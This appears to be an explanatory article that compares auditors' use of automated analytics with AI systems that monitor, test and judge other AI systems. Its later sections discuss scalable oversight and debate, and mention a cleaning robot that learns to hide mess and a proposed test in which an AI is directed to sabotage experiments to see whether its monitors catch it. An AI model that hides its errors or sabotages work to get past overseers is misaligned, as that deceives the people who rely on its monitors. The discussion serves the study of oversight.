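# What auditors' use of automated analytics predicts about AI systems that oversee other AI systems

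## Financial audits, automated analytics and AI systems that check other AI systems

A company's management prepares the financial statements that the company publishes. In a financial audit, an independent outside auditor gathers evidence about those statements and then issues an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves. Auditors do part of this work with audit analytics, which is software that analyzes a company's records to plan the audit or gather evidence for it. Such software can process every transaction from the year and flag unusual ones for a person to investigate.

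Companies that develop AI have similarly started using AI systems to test, monitor and grade other AI systems, partly because their staff can no longer read everything the systems produce. Auditors have worked with machine-made evidence for much longer, and their experience gives some idea of how people will treat such evidence when judging whether an AI system is safe.

### What an audit promises

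In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that perform them. *AS 1000*, its standard on auditors' general responsibilities, requires an auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance but not certainty, so the auditor accepts some risk of approving accounts that are materially wrong. The auditor must do enough work to reduce that risk to an "appropriately low level", which the standard does not express as a percentage. Auditors must also be independent of the company, keep a questioning mind, assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, and reject evidence that is "less than persuasive".

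Auditors use materiality to decide which errors matter. Under the US Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the total mix of information. Auditors cannot plan tests around that definition alone, so the PCAOB's *AS 2105* requires them to set a specific amount of money for the financial statements as a whole and a smaller amount, the tolerable misstatement, for individual accounts. If an auditor sets materiality at $10 million, the tolerable misstatement for revenue might be $6 million, because small errors add up and the auditor will not find all of them.

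A misstatement can be material for reasons other than its size. *AS 2810*, the PCAOB's standard on evaluating audit results, gives the example of a small illegal payment that could plausibly lead to a large liability. But the PCAOB concedes that auditors ordinarily cannot design tests to catch misstatements that are material only for such qualitative reasons.

### Who does what

Management keeps the company's records, prepares its financial statements and remains responsible for both. The auditors assigned to the company form the engagement team. The engagement partner leads the team and is responsible for supervising the work and making sure that sufficient evidence supports the main conclusions.

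A central team in the audit firm often runs the first analytic test on a full set of transactions and passes the anomalies to the engagement team, according to practitioners consulted for *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023). In 2015, the Journal of Accountancy's *Data analytics helps auditors gain deep insight* already described remote specialists testing journal entries, and the hope that software would test complete sets of data where auditors had tested samples. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), issued guidance on generative and agentic AI in 2026, mainly for the central functions that develop these tools, according to its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*. *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, a notice from the accountants' professional body ACCA,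 reminds firms and responsible individuals that they still answer for the tools they deploy and for the quality of the audit. The partner who signs the audit may therefore depend on a test that someone else built and calibrated.

Before the firm issues its report, a senior auditor from outside the team, called the engagement quality reviewer, reviews the significant judgments. The regulator later inspects a selection of finished audits, largely by reading the team's documents.

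### One journal entry, from ledger to opinion

A journal entry is the basic record in a company's ledger. It shows an amount, the accounts affected, the date and time, who posted it, and usually a short description. Auditors closely examine these entries because managers can use them to override the company's normal controls and falsify results. The PCAOB's January 2025 staff publication *Audit Focus* lists some typical features of fraudulent entries: seldom-used accounts, people who do not normally make entries, round numbers, and postings at the end of the period with little or no explanation.

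The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) describes how a fictional audit firm tests the journal entries of a fictional listed retailer. The case covers most of the steps and illustrates reasonable practice, but it is not evidence of how often auditors achieve it.

The team first checks that the ledger data are complete and accurate. No tool can flag an entry that is missing from the file, and PCAOB staff list failure to test for completeness as a common deficiency in this area.

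The next step is an automated test, in which an AI model scores how unusual each entry is compared with the rest. The tool also applies simple pass/fail rules, such as one that flags combinations of accounts that the firm's technical specialists consider strange. The firm keeps these rules because a model that scores rarity may miss a suspicious kind of entry that the company posts often. The tool combines the results, and the team must follow up every entry above a set threshold. An entry that breaks a single rule, or gets only a slightly unusual score from the model, may fall below the threshold.

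In the example, the tool flags some entries because their value is uncommon for journals with that description posted at that time. The team investigates one of them and finds that the value is correct. The firm's methodology also requires the team to understand why the tool flagged it. If the flagged value is right, the unflagged entries with the same description may be the unusual ones. The team checks those and finds that someone recorded their descriptions incorrectly, although the transactions are genuine. It concludes that none of the entries is fraudulent.

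The team records its conclusion in the audit file, along with the reasons for it and why the team believes the wrong descriptions are confined to the entries it found. The file should also briefly describe the tool and how the team used its output. The engagement partner and the other reviewers rely on this record because they did not investigate the matter themselves.

It helps to keep apart three words that people easily run together here:

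- An **outlier** is a result that does not match the auditor's initial expectation for the data. This is the usage of the FRC's *Addressing Exceptions in the use of Audit Data Analytics*, published in September 2023.
- An **exception** is an outlier that still needs investigation once the auditor has ruled out poor data, badly set parameters and a badly scoped tool.
- A **misstatement** is a difference between what the financial statements report and what the accounting rules require, in amount, classification, presentation or disclosure. It may come from error or from fraud.

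A shop's gift-card sales, for instance, can show up as outliers simply because the auditor set up the tool on the assumption that customers pay in cash or on credit. The FRC distinguished outliers from exceptions for analytics without AI, but the distinction also applies to the retailer's journals. The flagged entry was an outlier but not, strictly speaking, an exception, because bad descriptions on other entries had made it look odd. It was not a misstatement either, because the amount was right. If the data had been sound and the value still unexplained, the entry would have been an exception. If the team had then found that there was no sale behind a $2 million revenue entry, that would have been a $2 million misstatement.

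Even a misstatement does not decide the audit opinion by itself. Under PCAOB rules, the team adds it to any other misstatements that are not clearly trivial, includes an estimate of the errors its samples imply, and tells management, which may correct the accounts. The team then judges whether the uncorrected misstatements are material, alone or in combination. It cannot assume that an error or fraud is an isolated case. If senior managers may have acted deliberately, it must reassess the risk of fraud even if the amount is small.

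An auditor with sufficient evidence that the financial statements are fair in all material respects can give an unqualified, or clean, opinion. Material misstatements lead to a qualified or adverse opinion, and insufficient evidence leads to a qualified opinion or none. The opinion covers the statements as a whole, including the entries that the tool did not flag. The absence of a flag is weak evidence that those entries are correct, and the FRC expects auditors to have tested them in some other way.

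### Scalable oversight and AI overseers

AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the related problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check by themselves. The term has two original definitions, which differ on what makes this supervision difficult.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses cases where a designer has a good way to evaluate a system's behavior but can't use it often because it takes too many resources. For example, the best measure of an office-cleaning robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designer relies on simpler signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained on visible dirt may learn to cover the mess up. The paper proposes combining a few thorough evaluations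 with frequent, simpler ones. In one version, the robot learns from rewards on only a small fraction of its attempts, but the designer still judges it on all of them. This is similar to how auditors test samples.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) studies the version of the oversight problem in which an AI system may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills a task calls for. More time does not solve this version, since a supervisor could read everything and still not know whether it is right. No AI system was broadly better than people in 2022, so the researchers used a design called sandwiching, in which they pick a task that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get correct answers out of the model without expert help. Experts normally check the results,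 but this experiment used an answer key.

Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without help. The results come from a small proof of concept with two tasks, in which four people per task each answered 100 questions. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group whose unaided score was higher than the model's.

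AI output can take too much work to check, and it can be too difficult for people to evaluate. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both obstacles, and the first looks more pressing at present. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They argue that the volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. Auditing offers its closest parallel here, because an accountant can understand almost any single journal entry but has no time to read them all.

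An AI overseer is an AI system that tests, monitors or judges another one. These are distinct jobs:

- **Running tests.** Developers examine a model by giving it large sets of questions or tasks. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how language models can write such evaluations, or label the test data, in place of people.
- **Monitoring actions.** Here the overseer watches what an AI agent does as it works, such as the code it changes, and raises an alarm or blocks the action. Bodkin and colleagues cite an account of practice at Anthropic by Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent Claude Code. It combines automatic reviews with people who manage "by exception only". Auditors have worked from exception lists for years.
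- **Judging outputs.** An overseer can grade a model's answers, during training or afterwards. In a method called Constitutional AI, feedback from an AI system that follows written principles replaces part of the human feedback. In debate, two AI systems argue for and against an answer and a judge decides. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents the aim as accurate supervision of tasks too complex for people to verify directly.

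Researchers have produced a good deal of theory about the last of these jobs. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes experiments in which weaker language models judged stronger ones, and reports that the approach works under some conditions but fails when the gap in ability grows too large. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production, whereas automatic review of code and actions is already part of daily work.

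### The two chains side by side

The steps from raw material to final conclusion match up roughly as follows.

| Step | Financial audit | Oversight of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Ledger and other company records | Transcripts, code and logs of the model's actions |
| Automated check | Audit analytics | AI overseer |
| Human follow-up | Engagement team | Human reviewer |
| Conclusion | Audit opinion | Claim that the system is safe enough to use |

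The comparison is weakest in the bottom row. An independent firm issues an audit opinion using a materiality level set in dollars, whereas AI developers often make their own safety claims, which have no such agreed threshold.

Comparing auditing with AI oversight can predict how people and organizations treat machine-made evidence. In both settings, a busy person receives a list produced by a tool, often one that someone else built, and has to decide which items are worth investigating. If auditors under deadline pressure don't follow up on certain kinds of flags, reviewers at an AI company have similar reasons not to. This inference is an analogy even when the audit finding comes from a careful experiment, so it needs to be checked against evidence from AI work. The comparison cannot predict how accurate a given AI overseer is. Software that matches revenue entries to cash receipts and a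 language model that reads transcripts for signs of deception make errors for different reasons, so the error rate of one can't be used to estimate the error rate of the other. Developers have to measure accuracy directly, on cases where they already know the answer. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal for this kind of test, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage experiments and checks whether its overseers catch it.

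## Which analytics auditors adopted and how much weight they gave them

Audit firms committed a great deal of money to analytics before most of their auditors used it much. A working-paper version of *The Data Analytics Journey* by Austin, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) put the firms' pledged investment at $9 billion. Deloitte alone reported investing more than $650 million, according to the Terry College of Business' *Accounting's big bet on data analytics*. Neither figure shows which tools an auditor used on a given audit, or whether anyone relied on the results.

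### A count from 109 audits in Norway

Eilifsen, Kinserdal and colleagues (2020), in *An Exploratory Study into the Use of Audit Data Analytics*, published the first systematic count of which analytics auditors used. They first interviewed the partner in charge of audit methods at each of five international audit firms in Norway. They then gave a questionnaire to 216 people, mostly partners and managers, who had worked on 109 audits of 2017 financial statements. For each audit, someone with access to the file reported which analytics the team had used, from the decision to accept the client through the final review.

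The sample leans toward heavy users of analytics. The firms nominated 28 of the 109 audits because they expected a lot of analytics on them, and picked the others at random from their listed, large unlisted and small unlisted clients. Teams on 81 of the 109 audits reported using analytics at least once. The questionnaire covered 38 kinds of audit work, and teams used analytics for an average of seven of them across all 109 audits. The average was 9.6 for the nominated audits and about six for the others.

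| Use of analytics | Audits (of 109) |
|---|---|
| Testing journal entries | 74 |
| Calculating sample sizes | 55 |
| Drawing random samples | 51 |
| Summarizing ledgers | 41 |
| Testing the client's controls on extracted data | 37 |
| Matching amounts across two or three records | 36 |
| Assessing the client's key risks | 27 |
| Assessing the risk of fraud | 19 |
| Grouping transactions by clustering or decision trees | 10 |
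| Statistical regression | 9 |
| Forming the audit opinion | 9 |
| Text mining of contracts and reports | 3 |

Auditors probably use analytics most for journal entry testing because the international standard on fraud requires them to do that testing. Firms began to introduce standard tools for it in about 2005, after the requirement came in, according to the FRC's *The Use of Data Analytics in the Audit of Financial Statements* (2017). Far fewer Norwegian teams used analytics to judge where fraud was likely, which surprised the researchers because the profession had promoted the tools as especially valuable for that purpose.

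About half of the teams used software to calculate sample sizes, and about half used it to draw random samples. Software therefore often helped the teams take the samples that advocates of full-population testing had hoped it would make unnecessary. Microsoft Excel made up 60% of the tool uses that the teams listed, and statistical packages and programming languages together made up 5%.

These counts measure how widely the teams used analytics but not how much they relied on them, because a test of every sale in the year counts the same as a quick check on a minor balance. The interviews provide more information about reliance. None of the five firms had generally approved using a tool's output as the only evidence for a conclusion, though the engagement team could decide that it was enough in a particular case. For audits that the PCAOB might inspect, all five told their teams not to use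 analytics as the only evidence. A team could match every sale to a cash receipt and still test a sample of invoices in the traditional way. The researchers conclude that the output served mostly as supplementary evidence.

### The same pattern in Britain and Canada

The FRC's 2017 review covered 19 examples of analytics in audits of 2015 accounts. Sixteen came from its ordinary inspections, and the firms nominated the other three to showcase a particular tool. All six of the largest UK firms routinely used analytics on journal entries, but only one also used them routinely in other areas that inspectors generally examine. The FRC tried to find out how often teams used each tool and was surprised that the firms could not supply reliable figures. Some firms could show which teams had opened a tool, but not whether the tool had produced any audit evidence.

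CPA Canada, the country's professional body for accountants, commissioned the survey described in its *Survey on ADAs in Canada*. Eilifsen and colleagues report that 394 auditors answered, about half of them partners, and that 20% had used advanced analytics. Large firms used analytics more than small ones did, mainly to corroborate other evidence.

*Big Data and Changes in Audit Technology* (Salijeni, Samsonova-Taddei and Turley) draws on 22 interviews conducted from 2015 to early 2017, mainly in the UK. Some interviewees were regulators, but most worked at audit firms and had helped develop or introduce the tools. These people had reasons to promote analytics, which makes their account of its limits more believable. They described software that mostly automated procedures auditors used to do by hand, such as recalculating interest or reconciling two ledgers. One regulator said that auditors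 were using analytics less than expected, and mostly on journal entries.

Public statements from the same period were much bolder. Salijeni and colleagues quote a 2014 document in which KPMG promised to "transform our approach to audit", but a partner at one of the four largest firms told them that his firm was nowhere near using big data. The FRC found milder cases. A few reports to audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's audit, overstated the importance of the analytics, although none was technically incorrect. One firm described a tool as "launched" in its annual transparency report and later told the regulator that it was still being piloted.

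### Why use lagged behind investment

Dislike of the tools does not explain the gap, because auditors who thought well of them and could choose to use them often did not. On a seven-point scale where four is neutral, the Norwegian auditors gave 5.4 to the statement that their firm's analytics improved audit quality and 2.9 to the statement that they were personally hesitant to use it. More than four in five also said they had a strong influence on whether their team used analytics on the audit in question.

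Norway's financial regulator had told several firms that it would decide whether their use of analytics was appropriate only when it inspected finished audits. A team could therefore learn that its evidence was inadequate after it had signed the opinion. All five heads of audit methods called this a significant uncertainty. The auditors on the engagements seem to have worried less, since they gave a mildly positive 4.6 to the statement that inspectors accept such evidence, but they worked under rules set by their more cautious firms.

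In the United States, Austin and colleagues (2021) interviewed company managers, their audit partners and regulators, and found that the lack of rules specific to analytics confused and frustrated both managers and auditors. Some standard-setters interviewed by Salijeni and colleagues argued that the existing standards were flexible enough for auditors to experiment. But many auditors did not know how an inspector would apply those standards, and this uncertainty mattered for adoption.

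Auditors can analyze only the records that a client is able and willing to provide in usable form. Norwegian teams averaged 11 uses of analytics when the client had a highly integrated accounting system and six otherwise. This comparison does not adjust for other ways the clients may differ, including size. On 35 of the 81 audits that used analytics, the client did most of the data extraction, following the auditor's instructions. One auditor told Salijeni and colleagues that some clients were sensitive about the use of their information in benchmarks because they did not want to give away a competitive advantage.

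A new tool is most expensive in its first year, when the team is still learning which oddities are normal for the client. The FRC estimated that a complex company and its auditor need to invest for at least two years to get the full benefit. One Norwegian firm waited until its sister firms abroad had tested new tools and worked out how to use them efficiently. Its audits averaged 4.6 uses of analytics, compared with 11.7 at the firm that trained its audit teams most extensively. Clients hoped that more efficient audits would mean lower fees, but auditors replied that the cost of technology and training made a reduction unlikely, according to a Terry College of Business account of 58 interviews from the working-paper stage of the Austin study.

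A data specialist told Salijeni and colleagues that his firm could not get audit teams to stop doing the manual work they were used to, even after the specialists had run the analytics. This left the teams no time for anything more ambitious. Another interviewee said that senior auditors often asked for the traditional procedure as well, which doubled the work.

The four obstacles probably reinforced each other. If a partner is unsure whether an inspector will accept the analytic, keeping the old test is safer. But a tool saves money only if the team drops some of its old tests, so a team that keeps them all pays for both the tool and the tests. The partner then correctly concludes that analytics is expensive. This account is an inference from the interviews, and none of these studies tested it directly.

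### Audits won in a tender

Eilifsen and colleagues explain the low use with institutional theory, which holds that organizations adopt practices partly to appear legitimate to the people they depend on. Their explanation builds on a framework in *The Emergence of Data Analytics in Auditing* by Walker and Brown-Liburd (2019), which separates pressure from outside the firm, the firm's own efforts to win acceptance, and the individual auditor's judgment about whether a tool makes sense on a particular audit. In Norway, the firms were promoting analytics to clients, who choose the auditor, but had no comparable strategy for persuading the inspectors who would later judge the work.

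If that is right, firms should use analytics most on audits they have just won. Fourteen of the 109 audits were new to the firm in 2016 or 2017, won through competitive tender. These averaged 14 uses of analytics, compared with six on the 95 continuing audits. One participant explained that, after promising analytics throughout the bid, "you just have to use it".

The difference is large, but it does not prove that concern for appearances is the cause. Fourteen audits is a small group, and the firms had nominated four of them as heavy users of analytics. In a new audit, the auditor also has no file from last year to repeat, so habit and the cost of switching matter less, and either change could raise the use of analytics on its own. The researchers also list the cost of changing an existing approach, alongside client expectations and promises made in the tender.

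British evidence gives the legitimacy explanation some independent support. UK rules require listed companies to put their audits out to tender periodically, and audit firms told the FRC that this gave them an extra reason to develop analytics, because analytics set them apart from competitors. Inspectors saw one case in which a team ran an analytic only to give the audit committee some insight, not to gather audit evidence, so cheaper evidence can't have been the motive.

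The Norwegian researchers also expected limited use of analytics to persist until firms built them into their methods and reward systems, standard-setters and inspectors explicitly supported their use, and auditors found them efficient. Britain provided a partial test of this forecast. In *The use of Technology in the audit of financial statements* (2020), the FRC described analytics as "now routine" at the largest firms. It expected to see them used beyond journal testing in most of the audits it inspected of public interest entities, which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers.

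The auditing standards had not changed explicitly to address technology in the meantime, but firms now supplied each tool with written methods, training and central support. Central specialists therefore did most of the thinking about how the evidence met the standards. One firm required teams to use analytics on revenue unless they formally justified leaving it out. Adoption could therefore spread without new wording in the standards, at least in the UK. Reassurance from the regulator may still have helped, because the FRC's 2017 review had included examples of good practice that firms could copy.

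### From journal testing to AI agents

The more advanced techniques spread slowly even then. Machine learning can pick out unusual journal entries without an auditor first defining what counts as unusual. For December 2019 audits, one of the six largest UK firms had deployed it, one was piloting it and four were researching it. Five of the six had deployed smartphone apps, whose most popular use was recording stock counts. One firm told the FRC it was cautious about algorithms because if it got this wrong, it would get it "systemically wrong".

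Data extraction remained the biggest obstacle, and the firms still couldn't provide comparable figures on use. The regulator counted the uses it saw in the audits it inspected. Audit committee chairs similarly reported that automated tools were common for journals but less common for other parts of the accounts.

Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe much more ambitious technology. The FRC's example of a fictional retailer, whose journals an AI model scores for rarity, shows that by 2025 the regulator considered this use mature enough to illustrate reasonable practice. The FRC also said in *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025) that firms were increasingly using automated tools to assess risks and obtain evidence.

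The four largest firms have since moved on to AI that does more than score transactions:

- Deloitte announced in June 2026 that its audit platform, Omnia, would bring new and existing AI agents together under a single framework, as O'Bannon (2026) reported in *Deloitte Unveils Connected Agentic Intelligence in Deloitte Omnia*. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of several steps with little direction.
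- EY has been expanding its use of AI to make audits more thorough, and is turning some of its auditors into AI developers, according to Cohn (2026), in *EY leverages AI for audit*.
- PwC has also been expanding its use of AI while keeping people in charge of it, according to Cohn (2026), in *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight*.
- KPMG carried out its first AI-based audit of a UK-listed company, a pilot on a member of the FTSE 250 share index. The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) reports the firm's view that the AI asked better questions than its own accountants about some aspects of the client's finances and dug deeper into some issues. The pilot still needed human intervention.

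The KPMG pilot is the most interesting of these, because deciding what to ask a client calls for judgment, and auditors hardly used the older tools for that part of the audit. So far, the result is KPMG's assessment of its own technology on one audit. If it holds for other clients, auditors may stop limiting software to routine work.

The announcements show that the tools exist and that the firms want clients to know about them, but they are weaker evidence of everyday use. Eilifsen and colleagues reported that text mining appeared on three of 109 audits. Comparing that period with 2026 would require a similar count of how many audits use AI agents, out of a known total.

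### What this predicts for AI oversight

The audit record suggests three things about how an organization will adopt automated oversight. It will hand over routine checks first, especially those that a rule already requires. For some years, it will treat the output as an addition to older evidence. It will also publicly claim to use automation more than its staff actually do. The first two expectations rest on field data and interviews from several countries, and the third mostly on the FRC's observations. All three apply to AI companies only by analogy.

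The first expectation fits the limited evidence on AI companies' practice, where automatic code review is already routine and debate has no documented use in production. Auditors similarly adopted journal tests long before clustering or text mining. The reasons may differ, though, because auditors held back partly for fear of inspectors, and no inspector comparable to the PCAOB reviews an AI company's files to judge whether its evidence was good enough.

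The second expectation fits the evidence less well. Bodkin and colleagues cite Claude Code's creator as saying that people at Anthropic manage "by exception only", which means automatic review has replaced human reading for most of the code. Auditors could keep their old samples as a fallback because buying a new tool did not add transactions to the ledger. AI companies lose that fallback because AI also writes most of their new code, which increases the amount to review. The stage in which automated tools only supplemented human checks lasted for years in auditing, but it may therefore be short in AI oversight, or may not happen at all for high-volume work. This inference rests on one second-hand account of coding at one company.

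A company may also apply a different standard when it decides whether a model is safe to release. Staff who let an AI system approve routine code might still insist on reading transcripts themselves before they sign a safety report. Neither a company's coding practice nor a general statement that it uses AI to evaluate its models is enough to show which standard it applies to release decisions.

The third expectation is harder still to check. FRC inspectors learned that a record of who had opened a tool did not show whether the tool had produced evidence. A safety report has the same weakness if it states only that an AI overseer examined every transcript. That would be true whether staff had read a thousand of the transcripts and reached their own conclusion or had read none. To show which happened, a developer would have to report how many transcripts people read, how they chose them, and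 whether any conclusion rests on the overseer's judgment alone.

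## How a tool turns a million records into a list of flagged items

Software can test every entry in a ledger, but people then look mainly at the entries it flags. Two decisions determine which entries those are: what makes an entry suspicious, and how suspicious it must be before a person looks at it. Auditors and researchers have tried four main designs for the first decision. The second sets a threshold, which largely determines how much work the list creates.

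### Fixed rules

In the simplest design, an expert writes a set of rules, such as "flag every payment above $50,000". The tool checks each record against every rule and flags the matches. This requires no examples of past errors, and the auditor can see exactly which rule a record matched.

A rule can find only the kind of problem its author had in mind. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (2026) makes this point about journal entry tests and adds that some filter settings produce many false positives, which are flagged items that prove harmless. In *AuditCopilot*, Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025) call the false positives from rule-based tests "overwhelming". They found that large language models did better than the rules on synthetic and real ledgers.

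Rules also miss errors, and *Rule induction from exceptions and outliers for continuous auditing* (Tojiboyev, 2025) explains why. The ledger may lack the field that would reveal the error, in which case no rule could catch it. The rule may not exist because nobody thought to write it. Or the rule may exist, but the auditor set its limit too high or gave it too little weight.

Several rules together are harder to tune than one. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding* (Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a purchasing system that flags payments above $50,000, suppliers less than two years old, contracts without competitive bids, and suppliers in tax havens. A $49,999 payment to a 25-month-old supplier in the Cayman Islands, with no competing bids, passes the size and age rules but breaks the other two. A legitimate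 $75,000 purchase from a startup breaks the size and age rules. Each payment breaks two rules, so counting broken rules can't tell them apart. If the list is too long, the auditor can raise the limit from $50,000 to $75,000 but has to rerun the test to learn how many flags that removes. The new number of flags still doesn't show whether the removed payments were harmless.

### Suspicion scores

A suspicion score gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights of the rules that an entry breaks. Wei, Cho and colleagues, in *Outlier Detection in Auditing*, describe an audit team that used this formula:

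s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the entry breaks that rule and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the rule's weight. Suppose a weekend posting counts for 2 points, a round amount for 1 and a seldom-used account for 3. A round amount posted to a seldom-used account on a Tuesday scores 4, and a weekend entry that breaks no other rule scores 2. The auditor sorts the entries by score and starts at the top. The audit team treated entries scoring at or above the 75th percentile as high risk, and those between the 60th and 75th as medium risk.

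The ranking can save a lot of work. Svanberg and colleagues recount a 2020 study by Rozario and Issa in the internal audit department of a US county, which wanted to find payments the county had made twice. Only seven of 6,980 suspicious payments were real duplicates. If the auditors ranked the payments by weighted score, they could check the top 800 and expect to find four of the seven, though the other 796 checks would turn up nothing.

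This design needs a weight for every rule, and choosing the weights takes judgment. It also misses any problem that the rules miss. A serious entry that breaks only one rule can rank below a harmless one that breaks several.

### Outlier detection

An unsupervised outlier detector looks for entries that differ from the rest of the ledger, without needing rules or examples of errors. The auditor first converts each entry into numbers. Amounts go onto a common scale, and each account gets its own column, which holds a 1 if the entry uses that account and a 0 otherwise. Each entry is then a point in a space with many dimensions. A nearest-neighbor detector measures how far each point is from the points closest to it. Other detectors learn the common patterns in the ledger, rebuild each entry from those patterns, and give a high score to entries they rebuild badly.

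An unusual entry isn't necessarily wrong, and the auditor may not be able to see why the tool flagged it. Wei and colleagues ran detectors on 521,283 ledger entries from a real company, concentrating on areas where the audit team's suspicion scores were mostly low. They searched for unusual entries, accounts with extreme balances, and rare combinations of account, document type and user. The audit team rated 17% of the 41 selected entries as medium or high risk, compared with 82% of the 50 accounts and 70% of the 43 combinations.

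These ratings were higher than the ones the team's suspicion scores had given for 29 combinations and five accounts, but not for any individual entry. The researchers suggest that the auditors did not know why the tool had picked a particular entry, so they judged it by what they already knew. The ratings measure the risk auditors perceived, not confirmed misstatements.

The choice of algorithm strongly affects which records are flagged. In Fulcer, Gu and colleagues' *Application of Outlier Detection Methods in Audit Analytics*, an auditor picked 48 obviously strange transactions from a set of revenue records, and the researchers tried 265 combinations of method and settings. The best combination ranked 21 of the 48 in its top 100, while one family of methods found none. The researchers kept the algorithms that agreed best with the auditor, removed the obvious cases and ran the algorithms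 again. They acknowledge that choosing algorithms this way may make unknown kinds of problems harder to find.

They also used the approach during a live audit, in which auditors tested 40 transactions the tool had selected. One had no supporting documents and four had no matching payment. After two weeks of follow-up, the first still had no documents, which the auditors considered an important finding, and one of the four was still unpaid. Nobody knows how many problems the tool missed, because finding out would mean checking the transactions it ranked as normal.

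Researchers can count the misses if they plant the anomalies themselves. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) planted five kinds in the ledgers of four real companies and examined the first 100 postings that each detector flagged. On the largest ledger, with about 280,000 postings, three detectors scored almost perfectly on the usual measure, the share of flags that are real. On average, 98 of their first 100 flags were planted anomalies. But about 96 or more of those were the same kind, a posting to an account that the company had never used before. Such an account has its own column in the data, which makes it very easy to spot. A nearest-neighbor detector found only a third as many anomalies, but they were of several kinds. An auditor who relied on the usual measure would choose one of the first three detectors and leave most of the other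 risks unexamined.

Feedback from reviewers didn't solve this problem. The researchers retrained a detector on the results of simulated reviews, using a public synthetic ledger with eight kinds of anomaly. The number of real anomalies found per 100 reviews rose from 40 to 68, but the average number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. Reviewers can label only the items the tool shows them, so the tool mostly got better at finding the kinds of anomaly it already found.

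### Models that learn from past errors

A supervised model learns from records that people have already labeled as right or wrong. It then estimates the probability that each new record is wrong, and the auditor decides how high that probability must be for the record to be flagged. The model can weigh hundreds of variables at once without anyone writing a rule.

The labels are the main obstacle. Svanberg and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 labeled errors and an error rate above 1%, and advise against the method when the rate is below 0.5%. They put the typical rate of fraud below 0.01%, so auditors have the fewest examples of the errors they most want to find. The labels also come from errors that someone has already caught, so the model may not recognize types of error that have always gone unnoticed.

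More labels don't help if the data leave out the relevant information. Gronewald and colleagues gave one model the correct labels for the planted anomalies, but its first 1,000 flags included none of the anomalies that involved mismatched links between entries, which the model processed separately.

Auditors can combine the designs. Tojiboyev proposes investigating some outliers each period and using an algorithm to turn the confirmed misstatements into readable rules for the next period. The auditor then has to spend some of their limited hours on entries that break known rules, to cover known risks, and some on outliers, which can reveal new ones.

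### Why most flags are false

When errors are rare, all four designs can raise far more false flags than real ones. In a ledger with 1,000,000 entries, 100 of them misstated, a tool that detects 90% of the misstated entries raises 90 real flags. If it also flags 1% of the 999,900 correct entries, it raises 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags are then real, even though it classifies about 99% of the entries correctly.

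| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated entries detected | 90% | 60% |
| Correct entries flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real flags | 90 | 60 |
| False flags | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| Hours of review at 15 minutes each | about 2,500 | about 265 |
| Misstated entries missed | 10 | 40 |

The stricter threshold cuts the work by almost 90% and misses 30 more misstated entries. Finding those 30 would take about 2,260 extra hours, or 75 hours each. Whether that's too much depends on what the entries are, and this calculation counts them all equally. Almost nobody would pay for 75 hours of work to find a $200 coding mistake, but one of the entries could be a fictitious sale large enough to make the accounts materially wrong.

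The share of flags that are real depends as much on how rare errors are as on how good the tool is. If 5% of the entries contained a misstatement instead of 0.01%, the looser threshold would raise 45,000 real flags and 9,500 false ones, so 83% of the flags would be real. A tool can therefore produce excellent results on a vendor's test file full of planted errors and almost nothing but false alarms on an auditor's normal ledger. Those false alarms take time and can affect how carefully people investigate the next flag.

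### Thirty years of too many exceptions

In continuous auditing, software checks transactions as a company records them, or soon afterwards. The idea dates from around 1990, and its main users are internal auditors, who work for the company itself. Svanberg and colleagues describe a problem it has had ever since, which they call exception overload. Pilot systems in the 2000s raised more alarms than audit departments could investigate. Organizations went back to sampling or stopped using their systems, and some researchers suggested turning off alarms to reduce the number. A 2018 review found that companies did not commonly use continuous auditing.

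External auditors report similar trouble. Many respondents to an earlier FRC consultation found the large number of outliers a challenge, but most said that a badly scoped tool was usually the cause and that the volume was manageable once they understood the settings. Svanberg and colleagues instead blame the rarity of errors combined with rule-based designs. Both explanations are plausible. Careful setup can remove thousands of false flags that share a cause, but it would have to be extraordinarily precise for half the remaining flags to be real. To reach that level in the example above, a tool that detects 90% of errors could flag no more than about one in 11,000 correct entries.

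Researchers have proposed several remedies. One is to add more layers of rules and scores, but someone has to build and maintain them for each organization. Another is to analyze totals for a day or a department, which produces fewer alarms but can hide individual errors. Auditors can also investigate a random sample of the flags, but the share of real errors in the sample will be about as low as in the full list.

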